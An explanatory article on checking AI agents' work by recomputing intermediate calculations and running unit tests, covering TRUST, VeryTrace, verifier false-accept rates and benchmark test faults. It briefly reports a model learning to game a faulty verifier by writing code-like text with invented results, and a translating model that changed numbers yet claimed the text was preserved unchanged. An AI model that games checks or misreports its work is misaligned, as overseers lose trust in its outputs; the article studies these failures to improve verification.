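# Recomputing intermediate calculations and running unit tests to check the work of AI agents

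## The two checks and what their verdicts mean

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often calling tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine. Much of what agents produce is numerical results or software, and there is too much of it for people to review line by line. Two automated checks can do part of the review. The first recomputes the intermediate values in a mathematical output and compares them with the values the agent wrote down. The second runs unit tests, which are small programs that each run a piece of the agent's code on chosen inputs and check that it behaves as expected. Both checks use little computing power and usually give the same result on every run. But both can pass incorrect work or fail correct work, so anyone who relies on them needs to know which mistakes they miss and how often.

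In a mathematical example from *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), an agent is writing up experiments, and an accuracy of 81.8% in the data can accidentally become 84.8% in the text during a third round of revision. To catch such errors, the tool makes the agent provide a few lines of Python for every number it types, which compute the value from the raw data. A program then reruns the code. In this example, the code opens the results file, selects the entries with 12 frames, and divides the number of correct ones by the total, which gives 81.8421%. That does not round to 84.8%, so the number fails the check, and the agent receives an error message with the recomputed value.

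One coding task in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd ones in even positions, counting positions from zero. The task description includes three examples that can serve as unit tests. The list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12; five threes should give 9; and 30, 13, 24, 321 should give 0. If an agent overlooks the word "odd", its function will add up every number in an even position. That function still returns 12 and 9 on the first two lists, so only the third test, where it returns 54 instead of 0, reveals the mistake.

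An agent's trace is the written record of its steps, including its calculations and tool calls. A segment is a part of a mathematical output small enough to check by itself, such as the accuracy figure above. In larger software projects, an agent usually writes a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code, rather than a free-standing function. The tests often come from a reference solution, which is one that people have accepted as correct, usually the human developers' own.

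A verifier is any procedure that returns a verdict on an agent's output. Recalculation, unit tests and LLM judges (language models that assess an output by reading it) are all verifiers. Nguyen and Bagci put five wrong numbers in each of a set of papers and had language models review the papers. More than nine in ten of the reviews quoted a wrong number, but the reviewers lowered their scores by at most about 3 points out of 100. This weakness in LLM judges helps explain the appeal of recalculation and unit tests.

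### Where the pairing comes from

The term "segment audit" comes from *TRUST*, an April 2026 whitepaper by Huang, Tan and colleagues. *TRUST* describes a network in which programs, language models and human experts audit the reasoning of AI systems and vote on the result. Where several agents work together, the network gives each agent's output a validity score between 0 and 1. The score covers correctness, completeness (whether the output meets every requirement in the input) and adherence to role (whether an agent assigned to write code, for example, has written code). An output that scores below 0.8 counts as invalid. The evaluation also has two mechanical checks. For mathematical tasks it "includes a Segment Audit that independently re-computes intermediate values", and for code the auditor runs the available unit tests.

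Huang and colleagues do not specify how a mismatch or a failed test affects the score, so anyone implementing the two checks must choose a rule, and different rules lead to different verdicts. If the score is a plain average of the three dimensions, an output with 0.4 for correctness and full marks for the other two averages exactly 0.8 and is not flagged. If the lowest dimension decides, the same output scores 0.4 and fails. Similarly, passing nine tests out of ten might count as 0.9, which is valid, or as 0 if every test must pass. In 2021, Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided scoring code by the share of tests it passed, because a program can pass many tests and still be incorrect. The word "available" also does not settle how an auditor should treat code with few or no tests.

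Both checks are older than TRUST. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level problems whose written solutions include a machine-readable annotation at each calculation. When a model wrote such an annotation, a calculator, not the model, supplied the result. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) describes a program that recalculated the whole dataset. It extracted the annotated formulas, evaluated them with the algebra library SymPy and confirmed that the results were numerically close to the stated values. For code, Chen and colleagues published HumanEval in 2021, with 164 hand-written problems and an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed them. They credited the approach to earlier work, including a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023),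 in *SWE-bench*, applied it to real software, using 2,294 reported issues from 12 Python projects. A patch resolves an issue if it applies cleanly and all the associated tests pass, including at least one that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it. The best model they tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

### Four possible outcomes

An output is either correct or wrong, and the verifier either passes it or fails it.

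| | Verifier passes it | Verifier fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | correct accept | false reject |
| Output is wrong | false accept | correct reject |

The faulty summing function, tested only on the first two lists, is a false accept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a false reject. In one task from that benchmark, a reviewed subset of SWE-bench, a program that draws class diagrams ignores Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import.

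*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in model training and finds that different verifiers tend to make different kinds of errors. Programs that compare a final mathematical answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance because of an unexpected format, while unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. The finding about answer-key comparisons does not necessarily apply to a segment audit, which recomputes intermediate values and may have no answer key.

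The table depends on what "correct" means. Huang and colleagues give a medical example in which two traces calculate the right stroke-risk score, 2, for a 58-year-old man. One trace applies the scoring rules properly. The other compares the patient's weight and a blood reading with an age threshold, skips a rule, and infers high blood pressure from a kidney measurement although the clinical note states it outright. Passing the second trace is a false accept if "correct" refers to the reasoning, but not if it refers to the final answer. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues labelled training solutions by final answer alone and acknowledged that some of those marked correct had reached the answer through flawed reasoning.

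Two different numbers can describe how often a verifier wrongly accepts, and confusing them is easy. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass. A person holding an output that has just passed wants to know something else, the share of passes that are wrong. If *c* is the share of the agent's outputs that are correct, *a* the false-accept rate and *r* the false-reject rate, then

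share of passes that are wrong = a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − r)c]

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public tests flagged between 82% and 91% of wrong programs, which puts *a* between 0.09 and 0.18. If *a* is 0.15 and the tests never reject a correct program, the share of passing programs that are wrong depends only on how often the agent writes correct ones. That share is about 13% if half of the agent's programs are correct, and about 57% if only one in ten is.

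The same paper recommends treating a pass as "not yet falsified" and a failure as a trustworthy counterexample. The advice about passes is sound, but whether a failure can be trusted depends on the tests, as the `get_annotation` case shows. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found material faults in the tests or task description of 59.4% of them. Because OpenAI chose problems that were hard to pass, the figure does not describe test suites in general, but it does show that not every failure can be trusted.

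### A deterministic computation can give a wrong verdict

Nguyen and Bagci's check is deterministic. It makes no call to a language model, and the same recipe run on the same data gives the same verdict each time. They acknowledge that the check does not establish whether a recipe computes the right quantity. If a recipe counts 14 data series when the sentence means 12 distinct ones, the number will still pass, because rerunning the recipe gives 14 again.

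Ordinary program errors can be just as repeatable. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematical answer checkers that found a configuration that always accepts an answer that is off by one when the reference value is 10,000 or larger.

*TRUST* nonetheless assigns its computational auditors an error rate of exactly zero. In the earlier version, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) assumed this rate, along with rates of 5% for language-model auditors and 30% for human ones. In the 2026 whitepaper, Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the rate is zero "by construction" and that computational auditors always vote correctly. These auditors include programming-language interpreters and algebra systems, and their work includes arithmetic and running unit tests. Huang and colleagues expect them to handle 60 to 70% of all the items the network verifies.

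TRUST's safety calculation uses the error rate as the chance of a wrong vote on whether a piece of work is valid. An error rate of zero is close to true for the execution itself, since an interpreter hardly ever adds two numbers wrong, but a program can execute perfectly and still cast a wrong vote because somebody extracted the wrong formula, set too loose a tolerance or wrote too few tests. Adding more computational auditors doesn't protect against this if they run the same program on the same input, because they will all make the same mistake. The zero is therefore an empirical claim. Testing it means running the checks on outputs that people have confirmed as right or wrong by other means and counting the wrong verdicts.

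### What a false accept costs

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. When a laboratory scores a benchmark of hundreds of tasks, each false accept adds an undeserved point to the total and each false reject removes a deserved one. These errors can partly cancel, so a plausible total may hide many of both. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, on which the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the most common fault human reviewers named was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. A separate review by AI agents under human supervision put that share at 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Errors in such results can affect more than rankings, because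 the company also uses them in decisions about deployment and safety.

In training, developers have a model attempt many problems, reward the attempts that a verifier accepts, and adjust the model towards whatever earned the reward. A false accept therefore teaches the model to repeat a wrong answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, put deliberate faults into the verifier for simple arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model dropped the format and caught up later. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close, the false-accept rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. Almost every attempt then earned a reward, and learning stalled. The worst case was a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model began writing code-like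 text with an invented result, and Gupta and Joshi report that its success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier.

Random errors do less damage because a model cannot learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions at random, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without the flips. A fixed tolerance or a thin test suite causes systematic errors, which are more dangerous.

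Developers also use verifiers to choose among candidates: the agent produces solutions until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that false accepts then limit accuracy no matter how many attempts the agent makes. By the formula above, if one program in ten is correct and the false-accept rate is 0.15, about 43% of the programs that pass are correct. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that, on three code benchmarks, the false-accept rate of the tests is correlated with the accuracy of the model that wrote the programs, so a rate measured on one model's output may not hold for another's.

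When the verdict decides whether work goes out, each mistake matters on its own instead of averaging out in a total. A false reject leads to a second look or another attempt by the agent, while a false accept lets through an error that someone may then rely on. The resulting harm may be very small for a throwaway script and large for a drug recommendation. According to Nguyen and Bagci, co-authors are less likely to notice a wrong number in a results paragraph than any other error, and later papers are more likely to cite it. In a chain of agents, the harm can start before release. TRUST's repair procedure regenerates the faulty outputs and everything built on them but keeps the rest, so a wrong value that has passed stays in place as an input to later work.

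## Dividing a mathematical output into segments that can be recomputed

To recompute a value, a program needs its formula and inputs. Agents usually write both in ordinary prose, so a segment audit begins by finding and separating the calculations in the text, and it can't check any that it misses.

Suppose an agent prices an order and writes: "48 crates at $17.50 come to $840. Freight at 8% adds $67.20, which makes $907.20 in total, or $18.90 a crate." All of these figures are correct. The passage holds four calculations:

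| Segment | Calculation | Stated value | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 × 17.50 | $840.00 | number of crates, price per crate |
| 2 | 0.08 × 840.00 | $67.20 | freight rate, segment 1 |
| 3 | 840.00 + 67.20 | $907.20 | segments 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 907.20 ÷ 48 | $18.90 | segment 3, number of crates |

The last column matters as much as the formulas. If the agent had swapped two digits and charged freight on $804, its calculation that 8% of $804 is $64.32 would still have been correct. Only the link to segment 1 shows that the 804 should be 840. The links also show which values a mistake affects. An error in segment 1 affects every later value, while an error in segment 4 affects only the price per crate.

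In one step of the passage, the agent decided to apply the 8% to the price of the goods. Recomputation cannot show whether that decision is right, because the answer depends on the supplier's terms.

The checkable share is the fraction of an output's steps that a program can extract and recompute. If the freight decision counts as a step, the share here is four out of five, or 80%. It indicates how much of the output a pass covers, not how much of the output is correct. The share depends on how the checker divides the output. Merging segments 3 and 4 would lower it to three out of four, or 75%, although the program would do the same arithmetic.

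### Searching for equations

The way to find calculations that takes the least computation is to search the text for a fixed pattern, such as a number, an arithmetic sign, another number, an equals sign and a result. The search uses no language model, gives the same result every time and is fast enough to run while the agent is still writing. It works well on text with a regular format, like the annotated solutions in GSM8K. It finds nothing in the crate passage because the agent wrote "come to" and "adds" instead of symbols, so the checkable share of that passage is zero with this method.

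Many traces mix words and symbols. Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper on TRUST includes one in which a model works out how many days of profit a baker needs to buy a $1,040 cash register. A search pattern that ignores dollar signs finds "40 * 2 = $80" for the bread and "6 * 12 = $72" for the cakes, but misses "$152 (revenue) - $22 (expenses) = $130" because there are words between the numbers. The model later repeats the subtraction in plain symbols when it double-checks its work, so the search does find it, but a checker can't rely on a model repeating its calculations this way.

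A pattern can also match the wrong text. In the correct equation 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, a search for two numbers and a result finds "3 × 4 = 14" and reports an error that isn't there. A more careful program can parse whole expressions, but it still produces a list of separate equations with no record of which result feeds into which, so the freight charge on $804 would pass.

### Translating the trace into executable steps

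A language model can find calculations that a pattern misses. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite the entire trace in a small formal language, and a program then checks the rewritten trace step by step. The program keeps a record of named variables and their current values, which each step can add to or change.

The language has four kinds of step. A COMPUTE step contains a formula and the value it should give. For the first crate segment, these would be `goods = crates * price` and 840. The program evaluates the formula with the recorded values of `crates` and `price` and compares the result with 840. An LLM judge checks the other three kinds. An ASSUME step states a premise from the problem, such as the freight rate, and the judge checks whether it is consistent with the problem. A DEDUCE step draws a conclusion without calculating. It has to use one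 of a few set forms, such as "if A then B; A is true; so B is true", or a catch-all form for inferences that fit none of the others. The judge checks whether the conclusion follows from the listed premises. A CONCLUDE step gives the answer, and the judge checks whether it follows from the earlier claims, taking those claims as correct.

Each step also lists the facts and earlier steps it depends on. The program checks that these come earlier, which rules out circular arguments. It also tests conditions that must hold throughout, such as a robot never entering a blocked square, and sends any condition that has no formula to an LLM judge. If a check fails, the agent receives a message identifying the faulty step and tries again, for up to five rounds.

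The translation has two stages. In the first, a model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and conditions. In the second, a model uses that list and the trace to write out the steps. Zhong and colleagues separate the stages because a translator that already knows the agent's solution may adjust the problem to fit it. For example, if the robot's route crosses a blocked square, the translator might leave out the rule about that square, and the route would pass the check.

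This protection is incomplete because the translator in the second stage also adds any further assumptions it finds in the trace. An unfounded assumption can therefore end up on the list that an LLM judge later uses to check the agent's reasoning.

Zhong and colleagues tested VeryTrace on 30 problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 300 tasks of planning a robot's route across a grid, and questions about how people in a short story are related. The table gives the percentage each model solved without and with VeryTrace.

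| Model that wrote the trace | AIME 2025 | Route planning | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 3.3 → 26.7 | 8.7 → 36.3 | 36.7 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct | 53.3 → 80.0 | 40.0 → 78.0 | 27.0 → 48.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 83.3 → 90.0 | 60.3 → 89.3 | 36.0 → 70.0 |

The last row is the fairest test because Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking did the translating and judging in all three rows, so the other two models also benefited from a stronger model's feedback. In the last row, VeryTrace raised the number of AIME problems solved from 25 to 27. Chain-of-Verification, a simpler method in which a model writes questions to check its own answer, solved 26. It also matched VeryTrace on kinship, with 70.3%, but reached only 70.0% on route planning, compared with VeryTrace's 89.3%.

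These gains come from the whole system, including the LLM judges and the extra attempts. To isolate the effect of the mechanical checks, Zhong and colleagues replaced them with LLM judges and left everything else in place. The number of AIME problems solved fell from 27 to 25, the same number the model solved without verification. On route planning, the number solved fell from 271 to 260 out of 300, and mechanical checking did not help on the small grids. The results favour recomputation, but the differences are modest.

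The evidence for translating in two stages is similar. Using two stages rather than one solved one more AIME problem and raised the success rate on 150 small planning tasks from 88.4% to 94.7%. On 150 kinship questions, two stages did slightly worse, with 69.3% against 70.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the kinship stories contain few explicit conditions to extract, so the extra stage may only add noise. That is plausible, but chance alone could explain a difference of two questions.

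The paper also comes close to measuring what share of steps the program can check. The program handled 80.7% of the step checks on AIME, between 62% and 71% on route planning, and 2.8% on kinship. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all steps or only of those that the translator labelled COMPUTE. If they cover only COMPUTE steps, the program can check a smaller share of the full traces. Either way, the method can recompute little in problems that are mostly about language.

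Used alone as a verifier, VeryTrace passed 9.7% of the wrong solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones on the school-level part of ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning. About one in ten of the solutions it passed was wrong. These figures combine the errors of the translator, the program and the LLM judges, so they don't show how reliable the recomputation alone is. The system also takes much more computation than a pattern search, because the number of checks grows with the length of the trace, many checks need a language model, and each new attempt by the agent requires another translation.

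### Building a graph of goals, steps and operations

TRUST divides a trace into a graph with five levels. The goal is the problem, a strategy is a general approach to it, and a tactic is a specific technique. A step is one piece of reasoning that carries out a tactic, and an operation is a single calculation, code execution or tool call. Links between nodes show how they are related, for example that one node breaks down into others, or that it depends on, confirms or contradicts another. If a node fails, TRUST marks every node that depends on it as an inherited failure and doesn't check those nodes separately.

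In the whitepaper, Huang and colleagues work through the integral ∫x²eˣ dx. The solution uses integration by parts, the rule that ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du. Applying it once turns x² into 2x, and applying it again leaves an easy integral.

| Level | Node | Content | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | v₀ | Compute ∫x²eˣ dx | language model |
| Strategy | v₁ | Integrate by parts twice | language model |
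| Tactic | v₂ | First time: u = x², dv = eˣ dx | language model |
| Tactic | v₃ | Second time: u = 2x, dv = eˣ dx | language model |
| Step | v₄ | du = 2x dx, v = eˣ | program |
| Step | v₅ | Result: x²eˣ − ∫2xeˣ dx | language model |
| Step | v₆ | du = 2 dx, v = eˣ | program |
| Step | v₇ | Result: 2xeˣ − ∫2eˣ dx | language model |
| Operation | v₈ | ∫2eˣ dx = 2eˣ + C | program |
| Operation | v₉ | Combined: x²eˣ − 2xeˣ + 2eˣ + C | program |
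| Operation | v₁₀ | Differentiate the answer to confirm it | program |

A program checks five of the eleven nodes and a language model checks the other six, so the checkable share is 45%. None goes to a person. TRUST reserves people for hard steps and for goals and strategies that require expert knowledge.

Which segments go to a program is partly a matter of choice. Under the whitepaper's general rule, only operations do, so v₄ and v₆ should have gone to a language model, which would lower the checkable share to 3 out of 11. But an algebra system could also check v₅ and v₇, which would raise the share to 7 out of 11. Differentiating x²eˣ and subtracting 2xeˣ gives x²eˣ, which confirms v₅, and v₇ works the same way. The checkable share is therefore 27%, 45% or 64%, depending on the routing.

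v₁₀ is the most powerful check in the graph. The derivative of the final answer is x²eˣ, which proves the answer correct however the agent arrived at it. A checker can run this test without the graph, but few problems have answers this easy to verify by working backwards.

Routing can also go wrong. For the trace about the cash register, the 2025 paper shows a graph with 14 nodes. Seven go to a program, including the closing sentence, "it will take Marie 8 days", which contains no calculation. One of the two nodes assigned to a person is the model's double-check of its own arithmetic, which a program could do with very little computation.

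Such mistakes can be expensive, because Huang and colleagues estimate that a check costs no more than a cent when done by a program, 1 to 10 cents by a language model, and $1 to $10 by a person. At those prices, checking the integral once would cost between about 7 and 65 cents. Building the graph is also slow. In the 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues report that a general-purpose model can take 30 to 90 seconds for each of the five stages of construction, or 2.5 to 7.5 minutes per trace.

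In return, the graph includes the strategy and the reasoning, which a search for equations ignores. Checking the graph can still miss errors that span several segments, as the whitepaper acknowledges. To protect the model owner's trade secrets, TRUST shows each auditor only part of a trace. An auditor who receives "8% of $804 is $64.32" without segment 1 has no reason to object, because the arithmetic is correct.

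### The evidence for careful segmentation

Huang and colleagues tested whether the graph works better than simpler ways of dividing a trace. They had two models solve 10 problems from GSM8K and recruited 15 doctoral students in computer science to serve as auditors alongside programs and language models. They compared the graph with dividing the trace into pieces of two sentences, five to seven sentences, or a random length between two and six sentences.

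Each audit received an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that belong in the category with the share of items in the category that the audit flags. A perfect audit scores 1. TRUST scored 0.89 with the graph and 0.40 with each of the three alternatives. People auditing without TRUST scored 0.77, and individual language models that read the whole trace scored between 0.30 and 0.50.

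The gap between 0.89 and 0.40 is large, but ten problems are too few to measure it reliably. Four correct detections and one mistake would give an F1 of 0.89. If the audit had missed one of those four, the score would have dropped to 0.75. Even a method that fails on a quarter of all problems has about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. The three alternatives also have identical scores although they divide the text differently, which suggests that only a few verdicts separate the methods.

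The comparison may also reflect more than segmentation. The paper mentions that the three alternatives all used GPT-OSS-20B, but doesn't make clear whether the model wrote the traces or audited them. If it audited them, the version with the graph also had the advantage of human auditors. The experiment gives a reason to try segmenting by meaning, but it doesn't establish how much that helps, especially on traces longer than a school-level solution.

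### How a translator can hide or create an error

In both VeryTrace and TRUST, a language model restates the agent's work before a program checks it. If the model changes a number in the restatement, the program checks something the agent didn't write.

Suppose the agent had written that 48 crates at $17.50 come to $804. A translator that is good at arithmetic may record the correct value, 840, without noting the change. The program then recomputes 840, finds a match and passes the segment, although the agent's text still contains the error. The instructions for VeryTrace's translator make this more likely. They require the recorded values to "reflect the state changes from the assignment", which a model can satisfy by doing the multiplication itself, and they don't include a rule to copy wrong values unchanged. An error can also be missed if the translator skips the sentence or labels the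 calculation as a DEDUCE step, which an LLM judge reads but no program recomputes.

Translation can damage correct work too. In an example from the 2025 paper on TRUST, a crew digs a third of a tunnel at its original pace. New equipment then raises its speed by 20%, but its working hours fall to 80%, so its daily progress is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original. The tunnel takes 185 days, and the question is how long it would have taken at the original pace. The trace correctly gives 180 days. While building the graph, however, the model replaced a factor of 0.694 with 5/8 and changed the answer to "approx 365 days". Its closing report still included the claim that the text "has been preserved unchanged". A program checking this graph would find mismatches and reject a correct solution.

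To measure how faithful their translations are, Zhong and colleagues had a language model rate them from 1 to 10 on 400 planning tasks. The average was 7.72 when the final verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong. Little can be inferred about individual errors from such a small difference. On their scale, a 7 or 8 allows for minor omissions and additions, and a single corrected digit could easily count as minor.

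A simple text search catches many of these changes. A program can search the agent's original text for every value stated in the translation, and list any numbers in the original that no segment contains. In the tunnel example, neither 5/8 nor 365 occurs in the original trace, so the search would have flagged both. It would also flag an 840 in the translation if the agent had written only 804. It would miss that change if the agent had used both 840 and 804 in different places, so each segment should also record the exact sentence that each important value came from.

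## Recomputing the values and judging a mismatch

Once a segment has a formula and a stated value, the audit recomputes the formula and compares the result with the stated value. This is simple for a segment such as 48 × 17.50 = 840, but a mismatch is harder to judge when the agent has rounded its value, the formula contains unknowns, or the equation is not a calculation.

### From an equation to a verdict

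Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, describe a checker for symbolic mathematics whose procedure also suits plain arithmetic. It handles each equation in four steps:

1. The program reads both sides into SymPy, the algebra library.
2. If the equation has no unknowns, the program evaluates each side to a number. If it has unknowns, the program substitutes sample values for them and evaluates both sides at each sample.
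3. It compares the two results and allows for a small difference, the tolerance.
4. It returns one of four verdicts: the equation holds, the equation fails, the program cannot evaluate it, or the evaluation ran out of time.

The faulty expansion (x + 1)² = x² + 1 fails at x = 2, where the left side is 9 and the right side is 5. At x = 0 both sides are 1, so a checker that tried only zero would pass it. Two different polynomials of degree n or less can agree at no more than n points, so a few random values will almost always expose a difference. Still, "holds" means only that the numbers agreed, not that the program proved the equation. The alternative is to simplify both sides symbolically, which can be slow or inconclusive.

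When the program can't evaluate an equation or runs out of time, Elimelech and colleagues let the model keep writing. That is sensible for a tool that interrupts only when it finds a mismatch. In an audit, though, such an equation belongs with the unchecked steps, because counting it as a pass would inflate the checkable share.

Some equations are conditions to solve. The equation x² + 2x + 1 = 0 is true only at x = −1, and a program that substitutes x = 2 will get 9 = 0 and report an error in correct work. To avoid this, the checker skips any equation whose two sides contain different unknowns, such as this one, which has x only on the left. The filter catches many conditions but not all. The equation 3x + 2 = x + 8 has x on both sides and is true only at x = 3, so it would pass the filter and then fail the check at any other value.

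Assumptions in the problem cause similar trouble. If a problem states that x is positive, √(x²) = x is correct, but the equation fails at x = −2. The checker isn't given the problem, so it can't restrict its samples to positive numbers. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that it can reject valid claims for this reason.

**Rounding.** Checking whether the recomputed value rounds to the stated one works better than using a very tight or a loose tolerance. For a figure with two decimals, this check allows a difference of at most 0.005. Dividing $902.70 by 48 gives 18.80625, which an agent would normally write as $18.81, and a tolerance of one millionth would reject that. A tolerance of 1% would accept a total of $902.70 when the correct total is $907.20, because the two differ by only half a percent.

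Rounding errors can also grow. If the agent later multiplies its rounded price by 48, it gets $902.88. The multiplication is correct, but the result is 18 cents more than the original total of $902.70, which a program using unrounded figures gets. Rounding can shift the price of one crate by up to half a cent and the price of 48 crates by up to 24 cents, so the program has to allow for a difference that large.

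**Floating-point arithmetic.** Computers usually store decimals in a binary format that can only approximate 0.1, so 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004 and a test for exact equality with 0.3 fails. The format can also lose whole units in very large numbers. For example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0. Exact decimals or fractions avoid both problems and suit sums of money. Roots and logarithms generally need floating-point arithmetic and a tolerance when comparing results.

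A program that strips the units will reject "1.5 km + 300 m = 1.8 km", since 1.5 + 300 is 301.5. It will also accept "90 km in 2 hours is 45 metres per second", although the unit should be kilometres per hour. The program therefore has to convert quantities to common units before calculating and check the unit of the result. In business documents, it also has to recognise percentages and table headings such as "in thousands".

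### The agent's inputs or the source's

Suppose the agent swaps two digits and writes the freight charge as $62.70. It calculates correctly from there, so the total becomes $902.70 and the price per crate $18.81. An auditor can recompute each segment from the numbers the agent used, or start again from the order of 48 crates at $17.50 each plus 8% freight.

| Segment | Stated value | Recomputed from the agent's inputs | Recomputed from the order |
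|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goods | $840.00 | $840.00, holds | $840.00, holds |
| 2. Freight | $62.70 | $67.20, fails | $67.20, fails |
| 3. Total | $902.70 | $902.70, holds | $907.20, fails |
| 4. Price per crate | $18.81 | $18.81, holds | $18.90, fails |

Recomputing each value from the agent's inputs flags only the freight segment, where the slip occurred, and passes the wrong total and price. A check against the order flags all three values but doesn't show that a single slip caused them. When both checks are run, freight fails both, so the mistake began there. The total and price fail only against the order, so their errors come from the freight value.

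A segment can also match the source but fail when recomputed from the agent's inputs. Suppose the agent had written $62.70 for freight and $907.20 for the total. Adding $62.70 to $840 gives $902.70, but $907.20 is the correct total. The agent most likely calculated with the right charge, $67.20, and mistyped it, so only the freight figure needs correcting.

The first method needs only the agent's text, while the second also needs the source data and a record of how the values depend on one another, such as the one VeryTrace keeps.

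TRUST makes a similar distinction when it assigns blame among several agents. A wrong output is a root failure if the agent's inputs were all valid, and an inherited failure if any input was invalid. The algorithm judges agents in order of dependence, so it has already judged an agent's inputs when it reaches that agent. It also records a root failure when a message is altered on the way, for example if $840 becomes $804. A reviewing agent that approves invalid work gets a separate label, "negligent".

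If three different agents had produced the freight, the total and the price per crate, one would expect TRUST to label the first a root failure and the other two inherited failures. It would do so only if it recomputed the values from the original order. Huang and colleagues ask whether an output is "correct given its input and role", and by that standard the total of $902.70 is correct because it is the sum of $840 and $62.70. TRUST would then label the second and third agents valid, although both of their numbers are wrong. Its repair procedure limits the damage, since it would still redo the total and the price along with the freight.

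The labels can also hide a second mistake. If the agent that computed the total had also added wrongly and written $920.70, TRUST would still label its failure inherited, because its input was invalid. Recomputing the total from that agent's own inputs would reveal the addition error.

Huang and colleagues report that TRUST identified the root cause in 70% of cases, compared with 54–63% for standard methods, and used 60% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). These figures cover the whole protocol, including its checks on messages and its language-model scores, so they don't measure the segment audit's contribution separately. The abstract and conclusion also don't give the number of cases, so it is hard to tell whether the lead of seven percentage points over the best standard method could be due to chance.

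The crate order puts every input in one place, but in company accounts a checker has to find them. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 67 auditing cases built from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The figures in these filings carry machine-readable tags, and accompanying files specify how the figures add up. For each case, the agent received a filing, an item and a reporting period, and had to submit both the value the company reported and the value the agent reconstructed from related figures. The agent had tools for looking up figures and following the links between them, but it had to work out which ones to use.

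The best of 30 combinations of agent software and model got both the reported and the reconstructed value right in 54.7% of cases. It never misread the reported value, but it got the reconstructed value wrong in 39.8% of cases and gave an answer in an invalid format in the other 5.5%. The other combinations misread the reported value in at most 3.5% of cases, but got the reconstructed value wrong in 25% to 84%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the agent software, ranging from 15.9% to 46.8% with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

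Peng and colleagues selected filings that had triggered data-quality warnings, so the cases may be harder than average. Their category of wrong reconstructions also doesn't separate choosing the wrong figures from adding them up wrongly. Even so, when one of these agents reports a mismatch, the agent may well have made the mistake itself. Where many documents share a format, it is safer for a person to define the formula and its sources once and have a program apply them.

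### Checking equations while the model writes

Elimelech and colleagues use their checker to correct a model partway through a solution. The model runs on a graphics processor while the checker runs on an ordinary processor, so neither waits for the other. As new text arrives, the checker searches it for completed equations.

The checker splits a chain of equalities into pairs. For example, "F = 0.08 × 840 = 62.70" becomes "F = 0.08 × 840" and "0.08 × 840 = 62.70". The checker skips the first because a lone symbol on one side usually marks a definition. The second fails because the left side is 67.20. If the model had written only "F = 62.70", the checker would have had nothing to test. It also skips very short or empty equations and any it has already judged. These rules reduce false alarms, but they also exclude some equations the checker could have tested.

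When an equation fails, the system stops the model, keeps the faulty step, and deletes whatever the model wrote after it. The system then adds a short remark, worded as if the model had written it, that the line above is wrong because its two sides have different values, and includes both values. The model continues from there and has to work out the corrected derivation itself. The system intervenes at most three times per question.

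The test used 2,700 easy-to-intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics that the same researchers built. Three models attempted each problem five times without the checker and five times with it.

| Model | Correct without checker | Correct with checker | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
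| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

The overall gains therefore range from 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. To calculate the last column, Elimelech and colleagues ran the same detector over the finished answers from the uninterrupted runs and compared the ones it flagged with the flagged answers from the interrupted runs. Among unflagged answers, accuracy barely changed, and every 95% confidence interval for the change included zero, as expected, since the model received no feedback on those answers.

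Checking added little overhead. Each check took 22 to 25 milliseconds, and the models wrote 6–7% more tokens per answer, mainly because they redid the faulty steps. The checker caught errors so quickly that the system deleted an average of only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens per answer, depending on the model.

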